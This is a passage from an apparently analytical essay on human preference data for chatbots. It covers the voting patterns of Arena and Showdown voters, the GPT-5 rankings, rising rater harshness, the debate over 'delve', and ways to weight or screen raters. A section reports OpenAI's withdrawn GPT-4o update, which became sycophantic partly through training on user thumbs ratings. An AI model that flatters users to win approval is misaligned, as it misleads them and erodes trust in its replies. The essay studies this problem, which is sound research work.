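When each person casts only a few votes, a handful of people can't decide the result. Voters who made 20 or more comparisons supplied only 4.7% of all comparisons in Showdown, whereas about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data.

Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, gives similar figures for a site where people compare computer-generated 3D objects. Its 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes. The median user cast 8 and the average was 15.2, while 3.7% cast more than 50. The busiest 3.7% must have cast at least 12% of the votes, and could have cast about two thirds and still fit the rest of the published breakdown. The figures therefore don't rule out a small, dominant group of "super voters", although Ebert takes them as a sign that there isn't one.

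The public ranking site Arena had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). That is under three votes per user on average. The average doesn't show how much the most active users contributed, but anyone could calculate that from a log Arena has released, which includes a code for each voter.

Data from Arena's visitors also reaches the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that companies can collect prompts from comparisons that include their models. The researchers fine-tuned a model on training mixtures with 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, and its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose with the share of Arena data. They didn't train a reward model, so the experiment shows the value of knowing what Arena's visitors ask and like, but doesn't isolate the effect of their votes.

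Because each person casts so few votes, workload matters less than who chooses to vote. Chou and colleagues found that Arena visitors' votes on image prompts roughly matched those of PhD students, but both groups are enthusiasts, so their agreement is little evidence of how everyone else would vote.

### GPT-5 on two leaderboards

In August 2025 two groups of voters began judging OpenAI's new GPT-5, though they may have judged different models with that name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Arena added GPT-5 on 7 August, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests* reported that it ranked first on Arena for text, coding and images.

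Showdown's voters disagreed. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a blog post about GPT-5, ranked 22 models with and without an adjustment for length, formatting and loading time. Scale tested GPT-5, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, at three levels of effort. GPT-5 Chat is a separate version that skips this step.

| Model | Rank with adjustment | Rank without |
|---|---|---|
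| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 1 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 21 | 20 |

The two rankings differ in many ways besides who did the rating, so the difference in their results doesn't show that professional raters had tired of what Arena's visitors liked.

Arena and Showdown may not have tested GPT-5 at the same level of effort. Arena's log doesn't list the level, and on Showdown that setting alone moved GPT-5 by up to seven places. Scale's Showdown ranking also came nearly two months later at the earliest, and included newer rivals such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those rivals can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 also ranked below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on Showdown, after ranking first on Arena.

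The setting also differed, since Arena's visitors came to compare models, while Showdown interrupted people who were already talking to one. When Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, it found that voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies. Scale tested whether the setting explained GPT-5's rank by asking annotators to write prompts for comparing it with other models. GPT-5 won only 25 to 35% of these comparisons against the Claude and Gemini models and GPT-4.1, and a majority only against o4-mini, so the setting wasn't the main cause of its rank. A fault in GPT-5's replies would have produced the same result, and so would a taste peculiar to the workforce if the annotators came from the same one as Showdown's users.

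One possible fault is formatting. Scale showed voters the text exactly as each company's system returned it. Two earlier OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned text without headings or lists, and GPT-5 may have done the same. Scale's adjustment should have made up for this, but it improved only the low-effort version's rank.

The mix of prompts could matter because extra reasoning helps mainly on hard questions. On Showdown, 12.4% of prompts were about coding, 4% required formal reasoning, and most of the rest were everyday questions. In an earlier comparison of Claude models, versions that reasoned longer did better on difficult prompts and about the same on easy ones. But GPT-5 wasn't clearly better on Showdown's coding prompts, where its low-effort version ranked slightly higher than elsewhere and its other two versions ranked slightly lower.

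Showdown's voters tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Scale suggests that they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. Scale's adjustment for loading time therefore lowers slow models' scores, which may exaggerate how much GPT-5 declined with extra effort. Scale says that the decline appears with or without the adjustment, but the low- and medium-effort versions tied without it.

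The voters differed in profession as well as rating experience. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed more than 100,000 Showdown comparisons and found that a voter's profession helped to predict which model they chose, even among prompts on the same topic. On coding questions, for example, software engineers liked the Claude 4.5 models more than other people did. The overall effect was small, as knowing the profession reduced the average prediction loss per vote by less than 0.002, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a 50/50 guess. Small average effects can still change a few models' ranks, and Arena doesn't know most of its visitors' professions, countries or ages.

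To blame the gap on the raters, someone would have to show the same GPT-5 replies to both groups.

### Voters who became harder to please

Researchers can use Arena's log to test whether the same voters change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Visitors could choose either reply, call a tie or say that both were bad.

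The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters named a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

Among 24,508 voters who appeared over at least a month, the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so turnover among voters doesn't explain the rise. Practice at voting can't be the whole cause either, because people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Chen and colleagues think standards rose as chatbots in general improved. If so, people changed because they had used better chatbots, an experience that raters and ordinary users share.

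This evidence has two weaknesses. Arena identifies voters by internet address, which several people can share and one person can change, so some votes recorded as "first" came from experienced voters. The log also contains no text. Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of prompts, but visitors may have learned to write harder prompts in ways that these labels miss.

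The stable choice of winner is reassuring for anyone training a reward model on comparisons. However, the analysis tracked which model won, not which style, so it could miss a change in the style voters prefer. If voters came to prefer shorter replies, the stronger model could keep winning because it was more often correct.

### What thumbs record

Thumbs are more exposed to rising standards than comparisons are, because each one judges a single reply.

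The use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users was one of the changes behind the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. Restoring the previous version then took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A fuller account that OpenAI published days later also blamed changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when tested separately. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

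Before release, OpenAI judged the first users' reactions by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used the model. Like the training signal, all of these measures can favor a model for being pleasant. OpenAI trusted them over its expert testers' doubts, and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call". It had no pre-release test that specifically measured sycophancy.

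In this case the experienced judges were closer to right than the users, but they had mostly worried about the change in tone and style, and none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the episode doesn't show that they can reliably detect flattery. It is stronger evidence that replacing contractors' labels with users' clicks is not a simple fix for unrepresentative raters, because clicks bring in the users' own biases, including a liking for agreement.

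Button feedback also comes only from the users who click. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses feedback given through the buttons in Anthropic's Claude, about 76% of it positive in October 2024 and 73% in November. The researchers warn that people who click are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may be unusual. They don't report how often these people use Claude. Someone who talks to a chatbot twenty times a day has far more chances to click than someone who opens it once a month, so heavy users could easily supply most of the feedback even if they are no more likely to rate any given conversation.

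Quick ratings may also be more favorable than people's considered opinions. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned people about a chatbot conversation they had just finished. Many gave the chatbot a perfect 5 when asked for a score, but the scores a program inferred from their interview answers were lower and more varied, with a fair number of 1s and 2s. The program may have scored the answers too low, but polite or hurried users would produce the same pattern.

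### Whether raters taught chatbots to say "delve"

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that the frequency of "delve" in scientific abstracts rose from 0.58 uses per million words in 2020 to 8.50 in 2024. A popular explanation, and the best-known claim about raters' tastes, is that AI companies hired raters in African countries, that "delve" is more common in the English spoken there, and that chatbots learned the word from these raters' choices.

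For this to be true, preference training must have added such words, and raters must like them more than other people do. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested parts of the claim. They gave the first half of each of 9,853 scientific abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before preference training and one from after, and asked both to continue the text. The later version used "underscore" 29 times as often and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. It had also been through other kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

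Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to imitate a rating workforce. Participants compared pairs of abstracts on the same subject and of nearly equal length, one of which contained more of the words that the later Llama favoured. After excluding 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 choices. Participants picked the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

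In the earlier two-response calculation, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a 52.4% preference for one version would lead the chatbot to use it 72% of the time. So a preference too slight for anyone to notice could in principle make the chatbot's behaviour noticeably different.

It is less certain that the taste exists. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made about 19 of them and they covered only 30 pairs of abstracts. They also report a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the average differs from zero, not from 50% as it should. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors from an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce.

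The results for individual words also fit the theory poorly. "Nuanced" had risen more than any other word between the two Llamas, yet participants chose the version containing it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward, who noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. If so, people had already learned to recognise it as a chatbot's word. The experiment couldn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract containing any of the 21 most notorious words in case participants reacted against them.

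Most importantly for the claim about raters, nobody from Europe or North America judged the same pairs, so even a firm preference among the participants could be one that most readers share. Juzek and Ward say that later work hasn't supported the idea that these words come from raters' dialects, and they offer two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed, so raters may have picked up a general change early. Or people skimming unfamiliar text may treat a sophisticated word as a sign of quality, in which case the task creates the preference and anyone doing it would behave similarly.

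Evidence from other languages is inconclusive. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes Juzek's comparison of GPT-4.1's writing with human news text, in which the model overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasise" in 24 of 34 languages. A quirk of African English seems unlikely to explain a pattern in so many languages, but a model could learn a preference from English labels and carry it over to other languages.

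Labels from real datasets show a clearer preference for another phrase, "rather than", which recent chatbots use heavily. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* reports that in two datasets with human raters, responses containing the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning, after controlling for length. The increase was 9% in a dataset labelled by GPT-4o and absent in one labelled by GPT-4. Responses with the phrase may have been better in other ways, but open reward models also scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with another clause of the same length.

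The same researchers tested whether a preference for "rather than" in the labels carries over into a chatbot's own writing, and found no sign that it does. They had successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, write research papers. The model used "rather than" no more often after preference training than before. But Tülu 3 learned from GPT-4o's preferences, which favoured the phrase only slightly, so the result doesn't show what effect labels from human raters would have had.

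## Screening, weighting and replacing raters

A developer can try to correct the paid labels instead of switching to users' clicks and votes. The options are to remove some raters, change how much each label counts, model the differences between raters, or bring in new people. Researchers have tried versions of most of these methods, but apparently never to correct for a measured difference in rating experience.

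### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often make up preferences on the spot, and they propose checking whether raters answer the same way twice. A rater might see the same item on another day, the same request in different words, or the same two replies in the opposite order. If her answer changes, she may not have had a preference to report.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 136 cases in which one person had scored similar exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 70 of these, the replies to the same prompt differed, so the person may have had good reason to score them differently. Only 44 involved the same reply to the same prompt from the same model. One participant gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues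 judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases. They selected these cases for being contradictory, so the 44 don't show how often people contradict themselves.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people recruited through Prolific each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (harmful). Nobody saw a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues took pairs of differently worded requests that they considered equivalent and compared each rater's two scores. The scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of these comparisons. But there were only three pairs, and a single researcher had judged them equivalent.

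Their best-known results also come from PluriHarms, but use another measure:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within one type of harm / variance expected in random sets of her scores

A low ratio means a rater gives similar scores to requests about the same type of harm. A ratio of 1 means her scores vary as much within a type as they do overall. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the raters at the median and found that the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although their summary presents it as the effect of filtering. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

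They also report that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted scores above 50 as votes for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The 17 flips are 11% of the 150 requests, but the two counts together are 18.7%, so the published figure may include both. Keeping a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, and the study doesn't include that comparison.

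The ratio is a questionable guide to which raters to remove. PluriHarms includes both mild and severe requests by design. A rater who gives 10 to a question about recognising a scam and 90 to a request to write one is making a sensible distinction, but this raises her ratio, while a rater who gives every request about fraud an 80 looks consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher, since someone who condemns a whole subject gives even its mild requests high scores.

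### Whether consistency favours experience

Repeating the same item is a fairer test, but it could still favour veterans. A professional who always rejects replies that end with a note about seeing a clinician will make the same choice each time, whether she learned that rule from a client or adopted it out of boredom, while a newcomer with no firm preference will often reverse herself. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone can apply an unusual standard consistently.

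Suppose a developer shows 50 veterans and 50 newcomers the same 20 comparisons twice, and keeps everyone who makes the same choice both times on at least 15 of them. If veterans repeat 80% of their choices on average and newcomers 65%, about 80% of the veterans pass but only 25% of the newcomers. Veterans then make up 77% of the remaining raters, although nobody has checked whether their tastes resemble those of users.

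It isn't clear that veterans are more consistent. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled the techniques of social influence in AI-written dialogues, then relabelled their first 30 dialogues after two weeks of labelling about 175 others. Psychologists and communication experts agreed with their own earlier labels more than adolescents, parents and teachers did (0.514 against 0.394, where 1 is perfect agreement). But everyone had done the same amount of labelling, so this gap reflects professional knowledge or some other difference between the groups.

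*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes three annotators who sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9 and began to give longer runs of the same label. Habit or a change in the tweets could explain this. By contrast, researchers who examined the browsing records of professional survey-takers found that these people were no more consistent than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted their inconsistency ratio, and neither did a psychological score that partly measured familiarity with AI. They didn't test rating experience.

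A developer can use repeated items without removing any raters. If newcomers keep reversing their choice between a warm and a blunt reply, ordinary users may not much care which they get, in which case the reward model should give the two similar scores. A filter that keeps only people with firm opinions would hide this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, which would add roughly that much to the cost. They say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

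### Matching the population

Post-stratification keeps all the raters and changes only their weights. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) applies it to HUMAINE, a public ranking of 28 chatbots based on the choices of 23,404 people in the US and UK. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots for at least three turns, then said which was better overall and on four specific qualities.

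The statistical model extends Bradley-Terry to allow for ties. It gives each chatbot a general score, plus adjustments for how much each age, ethnic and political group likes it. To get a score for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues weight each adjustment by the group's share of the population.

Rankings varied most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots had nearly equal scores, so chance accounts for some of these differences. Chance is less likely to explain why age had about twice the effect of the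 other traits, since the groups were of broadly similar size. These figures do not show how much the weighting changed the final ranking.

The three authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. Prolific sells access to similar participants, so it benefits if developers conclude that they need demographically balanced samples instead of Arena's volunteers. It has released the data, which lets others check the result.

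Census weights can't correct for experience with surveys or chatbots, because the census doesn't record either. Suppose 80% of the raters in every age group are heavy survey-takers, compared with 5% of the public. If heavy survey-takers choose a terse reply 70% of the time and other people choose it 40% of the time, terse replies get 64% of the sample's votes but would get only 41.5% of the public's. Weighting by age leaves the 64% unchanged, because every age group in the sample has the same share of heavy survey-takers.

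Weighting can make the problem worse. Suppose that 20% of younger raters and 60% of older ones are experienced, and that older people are 20% of the panel but 40% of the population. Correcting for age raises experienced raters' share of the total weight from 28% to 36%. This could happen on a platform like Lucid, where professional respondents were older than the rest.

A developer could instead ask raters how often they use chatbots and weight their judgements so that chatbot use in the sample matches a good survey of the public. That would help with chatbot use, but not with the absence of people who never take paid surveys, since weighting can't recover the opinions of people outside the sample. HUMAINE allowed people to return, but its 119,890 judgements amount to about 24,000 comparisons, so hardly anyone can have taken part many times. Participants could still have completed any number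 of other studies on the platform.

### Caps and equal weights

Uneven workloads are common. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) found that a small group supplied most of the labels in four of the eight datasets it examined. A developer can cap the number of labels per person or give each person's labels the same total weight.

The table uses the earlier example, in which ten busy raters gave 800 labels each and chose the terse reply in 70% of them, while 90 others gave about 22 each and chose it in 40%. The last column shows the result of the two-response calculation with a penalty weight of 0.1.

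| Way of counting | Terse share of votes | Terse output |
|---|---|---|
| Every label equally | 64% | 99.7% |
| At most 50 labels per person | 46% | 17% |
| Each person's labels divided by the design effect | 45% | 12% |
| Every person equally | 43% | 6% |

The cap reverses the result but discards 7,500 of the 10,000 labels. Equal weight per person keeps them all, but counts someone who clicked once as much as someone who made 800 careful choices. The third method is a compromise in which each extra label from the same person adds less weight, because it adds less information. If 5% of the variation in labels comes from lasting differences between raters, someone with 800 labels counts 1.8 times as much as someone with 22.

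*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) is the closest practical test, and it concerns content moderation. In it, 1,000 people each saw 20 pairs of comments about different social groups and judged whether a moderator should treat the two comments in each pair alike. The researchers fixed the number of pairs because an older dataset had let people label as many as they liked. They trained a separate classifier on the labels from each demographic group and averaged the predictions. The averaged predictions matched the judgements of people in combinations of groups better than those of a single classifier that counted every label equally.

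Lerner and colleagues suggest that averaging the classifiers may have reduced the influence of groups that had supplied more labels. But averaging classifiers often improves predictions for other reasons, and they gave equal weight to groups rather than to individual raters. Their result is encouraging for equal weighting, though we can infer little from it about how equal weighting would change a chatbot.

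In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from 1,095 people, who each rated five replies for toxicity and other qualities. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict for each reply. The full set also contained about three times as many ratings, which could account for part of the gain. The researchers didn't test the effect of limiting each person to five replies.

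A vendor's cap on how much work a rater does doesn't restrict her work elsewhere, and survey panels' limits on participation have the same weakness. A rater who reaches her limit with one vendor can join another as a newcomer, even though she has already made thousands of comparisons.

### Letting the model account for each rater

Instead of treating all raters alike, a reward model can include a term for each of them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a trust coefficient, t, for each rater:

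P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t × (r(A) − r(B))))

A rater with a high t usually chooses the higher-scoring response. A rater with a t of 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative t tends to choose the lower-scoring response, so the model counts her choice as evidence for the response she rejected.

This works well against spammers and saboteurs but can do harm when raters' tastes differ. In the example above, the model can fit the labels perfectly by scoring the terse reply 0.85 higher, giving the ten busy raters full trust and the other 90 a t of −0.48. It would then count most people's preference for longer replies as evidence for terse ones. It can fit the same data equally well by trusting the 90 and reversing the ten, so we can't tell from the labels which group is right about taste.

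Comparisons with obvious answers would partly solve this, because both groups would choose the correct reply and earn positive trust. But each rater has only one coefficient, so the model would treat someone who is reliable about facts as equally reliable about length.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale. Some people give high marks to everything and others spread their marks widely, so the method converts the reward model's score to each rater's own scale with a slope and an offset. For raters with little data, it pulls the slope and offset towards the average. On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3.

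The correction doesn't change which reply scores higher, because multiplying scores by a positive slope and adding an offset keeps them in the same order. The model predicted 68.3% of choices correctly both before and after. The correction can therefore adjust for a rater who scores harshly, but not for one who prefers different replies. Raj also tested whether six traits, including age, education and politics, explained people's slopes and offsets. The only reliable link was with gender, which explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. Demographic groups are therefore a poor substitute for knowing the individual, at least for how people use a scale.

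A more ambitious approach predicts each person's choices separately and lets the developer decide whose predictions count. Researchers proposed this for toxicity classifiers in 2022 and called it "jury learning". A reward model built this way could take a rater's experience as an input, learn from everyone, and then score replies as an inexperienced person would. The developer would need records of raters' experience and enough labels from newcomers. The model might also lose some of the experienced raters' skill along with their habits.

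Developers can also learn a weight for each label from a small set of labels they trust. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) started with 155,577 votes from Arena's users. They repeatedly trained a reward model, calculated how changing each vote's weight would affect the model's errors on the trusted set, and adjusted the weights. On new science, mathematics and coding comparisons, the reward model's loss was 15% lower than with equal weights.

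Driss and colleagues took their trusted labels from demanding expert prompts and from qualified annotators or automatic checks, so their method moved the reward model towards specialists' preferences. In principle, a trusted set labelled by ordinary users would move it towards those users' preferences instead, but they didn't try this. The developer would need only a few thousand such labels, but any bias in them would affect the weight given to every other label.

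### Bringing in newcomers

Every correction that targets ordinary users' tastes needs some labels from people who resemble those users. A developer could routinely run the comparison of veterans and newcomers described earlier, much as survey panels do, by recruiting newcomers for each batch and having them label some of the same pairs as the veterans.

The timing of recruitment can distort this comparison. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, recruited people through Prolific in several rounds. Those who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. In later studies they recruited everyone at once. A developer who can't do that should compare several groups of newcomers with one another before attributing a gap to experience. Asking newcomers how much rating they have done for other companies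 would also help.

Replacing all the veterans would lose skills that people develop on the job. In the study by Markiewicz and colleagues, the psychologists and communication experts at first listed an average of 2.3 possible consequences of each attempt at influence, and 3.3 when they returned to the same texts a few weeks later. The other participants' average hardly changed. For tasks like this, a better plan is to keep the veterans and use newcomers to check them on questions of taste.

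### Whose tastes should count

Screening, weighting and replacing raters all require a developer to decide what the ratings should represent. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence, and exercising authority. A developer's reasons for hiring or avoiding professionals depend on which role the raters have.

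On the extension view, raters apply the designers' standards to more cases than the designers have time to judge. The best argument for this view is accountability, because a company that chooses how its chatbot behaves can't blame the public or its contractors when the chatbot does harm. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak to people, especially in their style. Long-serving professionals suit this role well. If months of guidance have brought their choices closer to the company's, the training has worked. The only faults are habits the company didn't ask for, such as impatience with warm openings, and designers can look for those by labelling a sample themselves.

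But most companies want users to like the replies, and Coyne accepts that designers' preferences can refer to other people's in this way. Raters then have to know what users want, and agreeing with the designers no longer shows that they are doing the job well.

On the evidence view, a rater's judgement matters because it helps the developer find something out. When a question has a right answer, such as what dose of a medication to take, this view strongly supports hiring professionals with relevant knowledge and giving more weight to those who are most often correct. When the question is what a community finds offensive, or which reply most users would like, the developer needs either a representative sample or people who are good at predicting others' reactions.

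Professional raters might be good at such predictions, and a developer could test them against users' actual choices. Lerner and colleagues' data give some reason for caution. They asked people for their own judgement and for their guess at the average American's. The two answers matched 73% of the time for LGBTQ+ participants and 90% for people over 67, with other groups in between. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because most people gave the same answer to many of the questions. Still, a veteran who assumes that others share her taste would make the same mistake when predicting users' choices as when reporting her own.

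On the authority view, raters have a right to help decide. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. One candidate did win, but whether a chatbot should say so is a question about its role in public life. A company that settles such questions alone imposes its judgement on all its users. A randomly chosen, representative group has a better claim to settle them, much as a jury does, provided the company agrees to accept the result.

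This view offers the strongest case against professional raters. People who applied for the work and passed a company's test weren't chosen to represent anyone, and they become less independent the longer they follow the company's guidance. Paying them isn't the problem, since courts pay jurors too. An opt-in panel with census weights also fails the standard, because its members chose to join. Ghafouri and colleagues' work is a difficulty for this view too, because if people often invent a preference when asked, a quick click from a representative sample is a weak mandate. The group would need time and information, which would make each decision expensive.

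Coyne recommends separate labels and separate methods for different kinds of question. He would leave a chatbot's tone mainly to the company, perhaps informed by what its customers like. That seems right for headings and bullet points, but less obviously so for warmth, because people in the month-long British trial became sadder about parting from the warmer chatbots even as they enjoyed them less.

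Developers who use separate methods still have to combine the results in one chatbot. If experts judge accuracy and a sample of users judges tone, someone must decide what to do when users prefer a reassuring reply that the experts consider incomplete. Coyne points out that this decision, too, could be made by the designers, based on evidence about what people want, or left to a representative group.
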